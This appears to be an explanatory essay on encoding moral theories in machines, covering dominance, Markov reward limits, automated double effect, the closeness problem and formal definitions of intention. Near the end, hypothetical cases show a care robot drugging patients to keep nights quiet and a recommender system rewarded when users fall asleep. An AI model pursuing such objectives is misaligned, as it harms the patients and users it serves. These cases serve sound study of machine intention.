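*Dominance* says that if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates it is a satisficing version of utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, an act must produce at least 96 to be right, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80. The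 option worth 80 is then right even though the one worth 100 is still available, which violates dominance.

Permissions to favour oneself can also conflict with dominance. The Stanford entry describes a person with two painkillers who needs both to relieve his own pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. It seems he may keep the painkillers or give them away. A theory called Schefflerian utilitarianism gets this result by using two rankings, one that counts only other people's welfare and one that counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the painkillers scores 0 and 10 on the two rankings, and giving them away scores 2 and 2. Neither option beats the other on both, so he may do either. Brown notes that this theory violates dominance.

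Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialism, because they show that it has content. Other philosophers dispute where he draws them. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that agent-neutral value is logically consistent with agent-centred constraints. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that a deontologist need not rely on agent-relative principles. Philosophers have no agreed definition of "consequentialism" that would settle the dispute.

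Whether a theory counts as consequentialist matters less to an engineer. The Stanford entry quotes Seth Lazar, who rejects consequentialism but recasts his own theory in its form so that he can apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the good is one thing or many. Brown's conditions are still useful for checking a design. For example, a hospital that wants each robot to refuse to kill, even to stop another robot from killing, can't install one agent-neutral ranking of outcomes in all of them.

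### Which properties matter, and how they weigh

Even when a ranking gives the right verdicts, it does not explain them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a format that does. It represents a moral theory by two components. One is a function N that picks out the morally relevant properties in each context. The other is a weighing relation, written ⊵, which compares *sets* of those properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, the permissible options are:

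R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}

In words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties at least match those of every available option.

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of why context matters. Taking the biggest slice of cake at a dinner party is rude. If there are big, medium and small slices, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice has gone, the medium slice is the biggest, so the guest should take the small one. No fixed ranking of slices fits both verdicts, because the medium slice would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it.

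A consequentializer could relabel the options, so that "the medium slice when there is a bigger one" differs from "the medium slice when there isn't". Dietrich and List show that if every option includes its whole context, some ranking will fit *any* set of verdicts, but such a ranking only restates the verdicts. Their own format instead uses the property of being the biggest slice on offer, which a slice can have in one context and lack in another.

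Dietrich and List treat killing in the same way, using Bernard Williams's story about Jim. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. They describe each option by how many people die and who kills them. On a theory that simply minimises deaths, only the number is relevant, so Jim should accept. Another theory adds the property "involves killing by the person choosing" and ranks every set of properties that contains it below every set that does not. On that theory Jim must refuse, and the captain then kills ten. Killing the ten is impermissible for the captain, because in his context that option has the property.

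Comparing sets also allows properties to interact, as Kagan's warning requires. In the earlier toy example, an act was equally wrong if it involved malice, killing or both. A weighing relation can rank those three sets equally and below the empty set, which separate penalties for malice and killing could not do.

The format does not help a designer decide which properties are relevant. If she admits every logically possible property, the format can represent any set of verdicts, however absurd. But it requires her to state the relevant properties separately from how she weighs them, which makes it easier to find what two designers disagree about.

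### States, histories and plans

A machine can take a feature into account only if that feature is in the description the machine evaluates. We can distinguish three levels of description.

| Level | What it describes | Morally relevant features it can carry | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | How things stand at one time | Welfare, such as who is alive or in pain | Whether the boy in the bath drowned by accident or by Smith's hand |
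| History | The sequence of states and acts | Promises, and who did what to whom | Whether Thomson's pilot aimed at the factory or the children in a single raid |
| Plan | What the agent would do, and to what end | Intention | Whether a nurse who means to relieve pain acts from kindness or ambition |

Wyner and colleagues' framework attaches value to states, which they contrast with attaching value to the transition from one state to the next.

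The boundary between states and histories depends on what the designer chooses to record. If a care robot has promised Patient 2 a visit, its memory can hold an entry for the promise, which makes a fact about the past part of the present state. Killings can be recorded in the same way, though the robot then has a larger set of states to track.

Intention is harder to include, because the same history can result from different aims, as with Thomson's pilot. His possible aims differ only in what he would do if circumstances changed. A designer therefore has to evaluate the pilot's plan as well as the history it produces, which requires a definition of intention for a machine.

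So how much the machine has to represent depends on which explanation of a case its designer accepts. The machine can apply Scanlon's explanation of *Drug/Transplant* with only a history of what each patient needed and what happened to the organs. To apply an explanation based on double effect, it must also represent the hospital's plan.

Special relationships involve more than one level. The description of a state can include the fact that the drowning child is the daughter of the adult on the bank, but the ranking of states must also depend on this adult being the one who chooses.

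### What rewards on single steps can express

These levels matter in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In the standard set-up the reward is "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The reward hypothesis is the popular assumption that maximising the expected sum of these rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

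Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this assumption mathematically. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

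Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, no matter which. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If the state consists only of the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four score higher than every other policy.

A case with two patients shows why. Suppose a robot visits Patient A and then Patient B, and can tell each patient their test results or leave that to the doctor. The hospital accepts either choice, as long as the robot treats both patients alike. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for telling A and for leaving it to the doctor, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same for B. The two acceptable policies score a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, while the two unacceptable ones score a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. Both pairs have the same total, a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

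If the robot remembered what it did with Patient A, the designer could solve this by rewarding it for doing the same with Patient B. The theorem therefore concerns rewards for a given description of the state, and a richer description can remove the problem. Abel and colleagues warn that letting rewards depend on history in general is difficult, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

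Inexpressible tasks are also not rare. In an experiment on small environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all the settings, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It also shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them, which is a problem for anyone who deploys a machine in several places.

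*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the 2021 paper gives only counterexamples for each type of task. The 2024 paper derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

Rewards may still be able to express moral constraints. A designer can easily attach −3 to every step on which the machine kills someone. But the machine adds up its rewards over time, so it will kill one person now to avoid killing two later, as in the second row of the table of killings. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can hide this problem. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, two killings six steps away score about −3.2, and the machine kills now. At seven steps they score about −2.9, so the machine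 does the right thing and refuses, but only because the later deaths are further away.

### Constraints that pay for themselves

The other consequentialist reply keeps V unchanged and changes the decision procedure. Since a standard of rightness need not serve as a decision rule, a consequentialist can give a machine the constraint "never let a patient die for his organs" if machines with the constraint produce better outcomes than machines without it.

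Whether they do is an empirical question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital machine identifies cases in which one patient's death would save five others, and that it is right half the time. When it is right, letting the patient die saves a net four lives. When it is wrong, the patient dies and no one is saved. The average gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 lives, so errors alone don't justify the constraint, even when the machine is wrong half the time. But if each such death frightens enough people away from the hospital to cause more than 1.5 further deaths on average, following the constraint saves more lives.

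Threats are another reason for a flat ban on killing. If a machine will kill one person to stop a gang from killing five, gangs can use such threats to make it kill, and they have less reason to threaten a machine that reliably refuses. Similar reasoning applies to an agent who expects to kill two people tomorrow. A machine's forecast of its own future killings may be wrong, or somebody may have tampered with it, so a flat ban on killing today could easily have better results than a ban with an exception for such forecasts. The indirect consequentialist reaches this verdict without having to rank outcomes differently from day to day.

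If this reply is correct, the expected-value formula may be the wrong decision rule to install in a machine, and the critic and the consequentialist could agree on every line of the machine's code. They would still disagree about why the code is right and what to do when the evidence changes. If patients stopped caring about what hospitals did with organs, the consequentialist would have to reconsider the constraint, but a critic who thinks patients have a claim not to be treated as a supply of organs would not have to.

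The indirect reply also doesn't change the standard of rightness. Scanlon's driver could let a sick person die so that five others get the organs, without damaging anyone's trust in medicine. An indirect consequentialist can say that we should train drivers, and program cars, to stop and help. But she must still say that driving on would be the right act in this case if it had the best outcome. The argument from identical outcomes therefore still works against the standard for anyone who finds that verdict unacceptable.

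Rule-consequentialism avoids this by making rules part of the standard of rightness. In one version, an act is right if it accords with the code whose acceptance by nearly everyone would have the best results. Two acts with the same outcome can then differ in rightness if only one of them breaks the code. But the rightness of an act no longer depends only on how its own consequences compare with those of the alternatives, so this is not consequentialism in the sense used here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philippa Foot, who found the move unsatisfactory because it gives up what makes utilitarianism compelling.

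## Checking whether harm is used as a means

A designer who rejects both consequentialist replies needs a machine that tests something besides the value of outcomes. Several groups of engineers have programmed one such test, based on the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, Thomson's two pilots differ because only the one who bombs the hospital uses the children's deaths as a means to victory.

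The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the doctrine in a discussion of self-defence. He argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than necessary. Later writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may perform an act with a good and a bad effect if:

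1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect does not produce the good effect;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

In traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect, no benefit can justify killing an innocent person as a means. A secular version can instead require a stronger justification for harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. On either version, causing harm as a side effect can still be wrong. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain, because that benefit is far too small to justify the patient's death.

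### From conditions to a program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, restated the doctrine so that a theorem prover could check it. A theorem prover is a program that works out what follows logically from a set of statements. Theirs needs these inputs:

- background facts about the world, and a description of the situation;
- a list of forbidden acts;
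- a utility for each effect at each time, which is positive for good effects and negative for bad ones;
- the agent's intentions;
- a time horizon, beyond which the program ignores effects.

The intentions have to come from somewhere, and a system whose intentions nobody can inspect can't be checked in this way.

Intentions also require a special logic. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, ordinary first-order logic allows us to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Intentions raise the same problem. A pilot who intends to hit the factory need not intend to hit the oldest building in town, even if they are the same building. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore use a modal logic, which blocks such substitutions.

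An act complies with their version of the doctrine if:

1. the act is not forbidden;
2. its net utility up to the horizon is greater than a set positive amount, γ;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect;
4. the agent intends no bad effect;
5. no bad effect is a means to a good effect;
6. if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to face the choice.

The net utility must also stay above γ when the program ignores every good effect except the intended one, so an unintended benefit can't make up for a harm.

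To calculate net utility, let μ(f, y) be the utility of effect f at time y, t the time of the act and H the horizon. Then the second condition is:

Σ from y = t+1 to H of [ Σ μ(f, y) over effects the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) over effects the act ends ] > γ

This sum counts a lasting effect once for every moment until the horizon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, and more effects must then pass the tests on intention and means. But a longer horizon can also make the utility condition easier to meet. If an act saves two people and kills one, its net utility keeps growing as H increases, even though the act saves or kills no one else. A designer therefore has to choose γ and H together.

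### Removing the victim

To decide whether a bad effect is a means to a later good effect, the program lists the entities involved in the bad effect, removes every background statement that mentions them, and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is a side effect; otherwise, it is a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the test with a stone thrown at a window. If we remove the stone, the window doesn't break, so the throw was a means to breaking it.

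They then apply the conditions to two trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley is headed for people who cannot get out of its way. Such cases are deliberately artificial. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares them to scientific experiments because philosophers design them so that one theory permits what another forbids.

In the simulations, two people stand at positions 4 and 5 on the main track. In the first case, the agent can save them by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second case, there is no switch, but the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of the main track, where he will stop the trolley and be killed. This resembles the footbridge case, in which the agent pushes a man from a bridge. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5. The program starts with an obligation to save the two people and derives an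 intention to do so.

| Condition | Switching the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | Holds | Holds |
| Net utility is above 0.5 | Holds | Holds |
| The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | Holds | Holds |
| No bad effect is a means | Holds: without the third person, the switched trolley still misses the two | Fails: without him, nothing stops the trolley |

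The program permits switching and forbids pushing, even though one person dies and two live in both cases. The simulations show that a program can draw this distinction, but they are weak evidence that it does so correctly in general, because there are only two and the designers knew which verdicts they wanted.

### Where removal goes wrong

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is imperfect when the two effects involve the same objects. If someone hits a window with a bat, removing the entities involved in the hit removes the window as well as the bat. The test still classifies the hit as a means, but without the intuitive basis it had in the stone example.

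This is a serious problem in medicine, where harm and benefit often come to the same person. Suppose a drug first makes a patient sick and then cures her infection. The sickness contributes nothing to the cure, so it is a side effect. But if the program removes the patient, there is nobody to cure, so it classifies the sickness as a means. A hospital robot using this test would not give her the drug.

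The test can also miss a harm that is used as a means. Suppose a robot could kill a contagious patient to protect five others. His death is the means of protecting them. But if we remove him from the background facts, the five are safe anyway, so the program classifies his death as a side effect. The killing could then meet every condition the program checks, unless the designer had put this kind of killing on the list of forbidden acts.

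*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), a later paper from the same laboratory, includes a case with this structure. It proposes that AI should guard guns and lock them when firing would be unethical. In one simulation, the prover leaves a gun unlocked so that its user can kill an attacker and save four law enforcement officers. Most people would agree with that decision, but the killing would pass the 2017 means test for a bad reason, which is that the officers would be safe if the attacker did not exist. Killing the patient, who hasn't attacked anyone, passes the test for the same reason.

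### The missing condition

The simulations omit the last condition, that the agent would rather not have had to face the choice. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it for future work because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. The 2021 paper repeats the condition and again leaves it unformalised.

They also take this condition to mean that the action is unavoidable. Without some such requirement, the program can permit pointless harm. Suppose there is a second side track with nobody on it. Switching the trolley to the occupied track still saves two people and kills one. The agent has no bad intention and doesn't use harm as a means, so the action meets every condition that the program checks, even though the agent could have saved everyone.

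Older statements of the doctrine of double effect rule out causing avoidable harm, even as a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the New Catholic Encyclopedia states that an agent who can attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that agents must accept extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm they cause as a side effect.

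Regretting a harm is different from being unable to avoid it, though. An agent could sincerely wish that there were no runaway trolley and still choose the occupied track. A designer can enforce the more important requirement, that the harm be unavoidable, without representing wishes, by rejecting any option when another would achieve the same good with less harm. The program would only need to compare the available options, but none of its formalised conditions does this.

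### Other ways to compute a means

Two earlier designs used logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia published one in 2015. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), its rules forbid an action if it is intrinsically bad, if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. The program traces causes through the form of its rules, without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya instead used counterfactuals to decide whether harm was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise this work but object that both programs use a kind of logic that handles knowledge and intention badly, as in the example of Moe and the knife.

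*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that can judge an act by several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. If the principles disagree, a robot can pause and ask a person. HERA represents a situation as a network of true-or-false variables, with equations that specify which variables depend on which. One event is a "but-for" cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. To test whether a harm is a means, HERA sets the harm to false, leaves the action in place, and checks whether the good effect disappears.

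In one of its test cases, a care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie gets him to exercise, which improves his health. The false belief is worth −1 and his health +5. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but double effect forbids it because Mr. Smith would not exercise without the false belief.

In another case, a boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would also die if the boat sank.

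In their model, the verdict doesn't depend on his being doomed, although that explanation suggests it does. Suppose we change the equations so that he alone would have survived the sinking. Throwing him overboard would then cause his death. But the other three survive because the boat has lost his weight, and they would still survive if he stayed alive in the water. His death is therefore not a means, and the act still meets all five of HERA's conditions.

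HERA can also represent uncertainty about what is good, which the 2017 theorem prover cannot. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot must either kill three people or bake them a cake, and is uncertain whether deaths or cakes are good. It initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to killing being permissible under double effect. This probability does not change when the robot observes someone praising a cake, but falls to 20 per cent when it observes someone condemning a death. Double effect does not protect against badly wrong utilities, because the program uses them to decide which effects count as harms.

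Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend this approach from single acts to sequences of acts. Harm can be a means in a plan even when checking each act separately doesn't reveal this. In their example, someone switches on a light and lights a candle to make an object in a room visible. The illumination is a means to seeing the object. But if we delete the illumination from only one of the two acts, the room remains lit and we wrongly conclude that the illumination was not needed. The test therefore has to try deleting an effect from every combination of the acts that produce it, which can mean many checks for a long plan.

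Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had sketched a simpler definition for planning systems, in which one effect is a means to another if an earlier act requires the first and a later act produces the second. This definition only establishes the order of events. The 2019 paper objects that different acts can serve different parts of a goal, so an earlier act may have nothing to do with what a later one achieves.

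*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model of causes and effects. It distinguishes a causal account, on which a decision harms someone if it causes harm, from a counterfactual account, on which it harms someone who would have been better off without it. The paper does not automate double effect, but doing so would require a causal model to judge what a machine's plan relies on, and the relevant model is presumably the machine's own.

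### The closeness problem

The terror bomber could argue that he doesn't need the children to die. He only needs the enemy to believe, until it surrenders, that they are dead. Their deaths would then be a side effect of making them appear dead, and he would pass the test. If such redescriptions work, a defender of almost any killing can use one.

Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the harm is so close to the agent's means that it seems artificial to separate them. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, credits Philippa Foot with raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people who oppose abortion even to save a woman's life would still let a surgeon remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. In both operations, the surgeon wants to save the woman and the foetus dies. It is hard to explain why the death would be a means in the abortion but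 a side effect in the cancer operation. The encyclopedia reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

Whether a program classifies a harm as a means can depend on how an engineer writes the model, even when the case itself is unchanged. In the 2019 version of the footbridge case, the man has two possible states, "on the bridge" and "dead on the track". If the program deletes the second, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means. But a designer could just as reasonably record his position and his survival separately. The program could then delete his death while leaving his body on the track, where it would still stop the trolley, so his death would count as a side effect.

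The 2019 model would still forbid pushing the man, because its designers gave the act itself a value of −1. But that condition rules out pushing regardless of how the man's death contributes to the rescue.

Removing the whole victim avoids this problem, since his body and his death disappear together. The two kinds of test fail in different cases:

| Harm | Remove the victim | Delete only the harm |
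|---|---|---|
| A man's death when his body stops the trolley | Means | Side effect, if the model separates his death from his position |
| Sickness from a drug that later cures the same patient | Means | Side effect |
| The death of a contagious patient, killed to protect others | Side effect | Means |

Deleting only the harm gives the right answer in the last two rows. In the first row, the answer depends on how the designer wrote the model. A designer might run both tests and reject an act if either classifies the harm as a means. Doing so would catch the first and third cases but would still forbid giving the patient the drug.

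The philosopher Warren Quinn's reply to the closeness problem resembles the test of removing the victim. He distinguishes direct agency, in which the agent harms the victim by deliberately involving him in something that serves the agent's purpose, from indirect agency, in which the victim's involvement plays no such part. The terror bomber acts through direct agency because he needs the children to be under his bombs, whether or not he needs them to die. The man on the footbridge is involved in the same way. Quinn's distinction explains what seems wrong in these cases better than a debate about whether death was strictly necessary.

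But Quinn's account also covers acts that seem permissible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation deliberately involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation contributed to the harm. Quinn says that direct agency requires a greater benefit than indirect agency to justify the same harm, not that it is always wrong. A program could copy this by replacing the flat ban on harmful means with a higher value of γ.

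People's moral judgments may also affect how they describe a case. The encyclopedia cites research by Joshua Knobe suggesting that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Its example is a person who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that this person intended the worker's death, but not say the same of someone who diverted the trolley to save five people. A program would treat the worker's death as a side effect in both cases and reject the first act because a flower is worth too little. That consistency is useful, but a designer who already disapproves of an act could still combine its harm and its useful effect in one variable.

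### Permitted uses of harm

Even a test that always identified harm used as a means would be too strict if such harm is sometimes permissible. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a patient's life, although losing the leg harms the patient and is the means of saving him. The automated versions forbid using any effect with negative utility as a means to a good one, however small the harm and whoever suffers it, while traditional versions are mainly about grave harms, especially killing.

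A designer could restrict the ban to harming one person for another's benefit. This would allow the amputation but also raise the question of consent. Most people admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, using his body to protect the others. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved him onto it, we would say that person intended the harm as a means. The soldier's body shields the others in both cases, so a program that examined only causes could not explain why we judge them differently.

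Thomson's *Loop* case is harder to deal with, because the victim neither benefits nor consents. A trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them. One person is on the side track, and if he were not there to stop the trolley, it would go around the loop and kill the five. Liao (2008) explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* that the agent needs the trolley to hit him, as in the footbridge case. Yet Thomson thinks the agent may turn the trolley, since an extra bit of track seems to make no moral difference. She concludes that we should give up double effect.

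Thomson's verdict on *Loop* is open to doubt, and respondents to one online survey split about evenly on a similar case. She also used *Loop* to argue against the Kantian ban on treating people merely as means. Kahn, in *Kantian Trolleyology*, finds no evidence that this argument is widely accepted.

Frances Kamm accepts that turning the trolley is permissible and revises the doctrine to allow it. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order that* an effect occurs from acting *because* it will occur. In her example, people want to throw a party for fun but would not do it if they had to clean up alone. They hold the party partly because they expect their guests to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

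Kamm thinks the same is true of *Loop*. The agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new danger, that the trolley will circle around and hit them from behind, but it will hit the person on the loop first and stop. The agent therefore acts because the trolley will hit him, not in order to make it hit him. As evidence, Kamm points out that if the trolley were about to jump over him, the agent need not be willing to give it an extra push so that it hit him. The agent could even turn the trolley and then try to pull him out of the way.

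Liao objects that the goal is to stop the trolley from hitting the five people at all, not just from the front, since being hit from behind would also kill them. Hitting the one person is a means to that goal. Pruss (2022) makes much the same objection, though he thinks triple effect works when the original goal is worthwhile in itself. In his religious example, God allows Adam and Eve to exercise free will, which is good in itself, even though they may sin, because great goods will come of it.

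Liao also rejects the extra push as a test of intention. Suppose your enemy asks you to pass him a tray of nuts, and you know that he has a deadly allergy but he does not know what is on the tray. You pass it so that he will die, but you would not try again if he decided not to eat. You still intend to kill him. A machine's unwillingness to try again is therefore poor evidence that it did not intend a harm.

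His other objection is that Kamm's distinction may not matter morally even if it is real. Suppose you invite a wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but you wouldn't invite him unless you expected him to insist on paying. You aren't inviting him in order to make him pay, yet you seem to be taking advantage of him. If so, acting "because of" a harm can also be a way of using someone.

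Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their version of double effect includes triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm to be a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Any act that meets their stricter conditions would therefore also satisfy triple effect. But their program would still forbid turning the trolley in *Loop*, because the five would die if the person on the side track were removed. To permit turning it, a designer would have to drop the means condition and rely on the ban on intended harm. But in their second simulation, pushing the man failed only the means condition, so dropping that condition would permit pushing him too.

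Quinn's higher threshold doesn't help either. In both *Loop* and the footbridge case, the agent saves five people by having the trolley hit one, so any threshold based on those numbers permits both acts or forbids both. Thomson later argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley even when the track has no loop, which removes part of the conflict. A designer who wants to permit turning the trolley in *Loop* but forbid pushing needs another way to distinguish them, such as whether the machine redirects an existing danger or puts a person in its path.

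## What intention and motive could mean in a machine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover needs a list of the agent's intentions before it can apply the conditions of double effect. Their simulated agent could supply this list because it reasons with explicit statements about what it intends. A machine that multiplies probabilities by values contains no such statements, and neither does a neural network trained on rewards. To test what these machines intend, a designer must first define intention in terms of something the machines contain.

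Under the main definitions, whether an agent intends an effect depends on whether it would still prefer the same act if the effect were going to happen anyway.

### Guaranteeing the effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for an agent that maximises expected utility. Like HERA, they describe a situation by variables and equations, and they add the agent's probabilities and values. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of act a. Let EU(a′ | O as under a) be the expected utility of another act, a′, when the variables in O keep the values that a would have given them. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if, for some alternative a′:

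EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ | O as under a)

and no smaller set of variables meets this condition. In words, once the agent has O for free, it no longer has a reason to prefer a. If only a group of variables meets the condition together, the agent intends to affect each of them.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. In one version, only Rufus's death benefits Louis, and it is worth 100 to him. In another, each death is worth 50. Going to jail would be a loss of 200. This report assumes a 10 per cent chance of jail, so his expected loss from jail is 20.

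| | Plants the bomb | Doesn't, but Rufus dies anyway | Doesn't, but Sibella dies anyway | Doesn't, but both die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Rufus's death is worth anything | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each death is worth 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis would leave the bomb at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. He doesn't intend to affect whether Sibella dies, since guaranteeing her death would not stop him. In the second version, guaranteeing either death alone would not stop him, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends to affect both. A simpler definition that checked one effect at a time would imply that he intended neither.

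What an agent is judged to intend can depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to spare his shoes as well, because he would have saved Tom and Jim if his shoes had been safe. Only the second comparison reveals what is wrong with his choice, and a modeller might not think to include it.

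So far the definition covers only what an agent intends to *affect*. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a result only if it is the best of the results the agent thinks possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition goes wrong. Suppose a recommender system gets a high score when a user watches what it shows, and the highest score of all when the user falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make anyone fall asleep. Yet sleep is the best possible result, so the 2018 definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues guarantee the effect only in particular circumstances.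 If π is the policy that the machine follows and π̂ is an alternative, it intends the effects Y in circumstances w when:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ | Y as under π, in w)

and no smaller set of effects or circumstances will do. The sleeping user would have "watched" whatever the system recommended, so those circumstances drop out. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent intentionally causes an effect only if its decision is a cause of that effect in its own model of the world.

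Both definitions exclude side effects, even certain ones. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Lawyers sometimes use a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone aims at. A person who blows up an airliner to claim insurance on the plane indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. A designer who wants to automate double effect needs the narrower notion, because the wider one would remove the doctrine's distinction between intended harm and side effects.

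### Two robots and a painkiller

Suppose two care robots each give a patient a strong painkiller at night. The drug relieves the patient's pain but also makes him too drowsy to ring for help. Robot 1 scores 5 for relieving pain. Robot 2 scores 5 for a night without calls. Both lose 2 if the patient is drowsy, since drowsy patients may fall, and 1 for using a dose. An observer would see no difference between the robots, since both give the drug and both patients end up free of pain, drowsy and quiet.

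| | Robot 1 (pain relief) | Robot 2 (quiet nights) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold it, but the patient is drowsy anyway | −2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Give it, but drowsy patients still ring | 2 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Give it to a patient who is not in pain | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 |

The third row applies the definition to a case where the patient would be drowsy anyway. Robot 2 would then do better by withholding the drug (3 against 2), so it intends the drowsiness. Robot 1 would still give the drug, so for Robot 1 the drowsiness is a side effect. The fourth row supports the same conclusion, because Robot 2 stops giving the drug when drowsiness no longer prevents calls.

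The patient is in pain tonight, so anyone who agrees with Thomson that intention bears only on blame will say that either robot may give him the drug. But the hospital, like the commander with her two pilots, still has reason to care which robot it has, because when the patient's pain stops, Robot 1 stops giving him the drug and Robot 2 keeps giving it (see the last row).

The definition doesn't solve the closeness problem. In *Loop*, the agent intends the man's death only if the model has a single variable for the hit and the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest using a single variable for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. For a machine, that would mean using the variables in its own model, if researchers can identify them.

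### Inferring intention from a choice

People judge one another's intentions without seeing anyone's utility function. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, modeled how they might do this. The model represents a choice as an influence diagram, a network with nodes for decisions, states of the world and utilities. It finds the best plan, then deletes nodes and solves the diagram again. The intention is the smallest set of nodes whose deletion changes the plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that this earlier method agrees with theirs on the standard examples.

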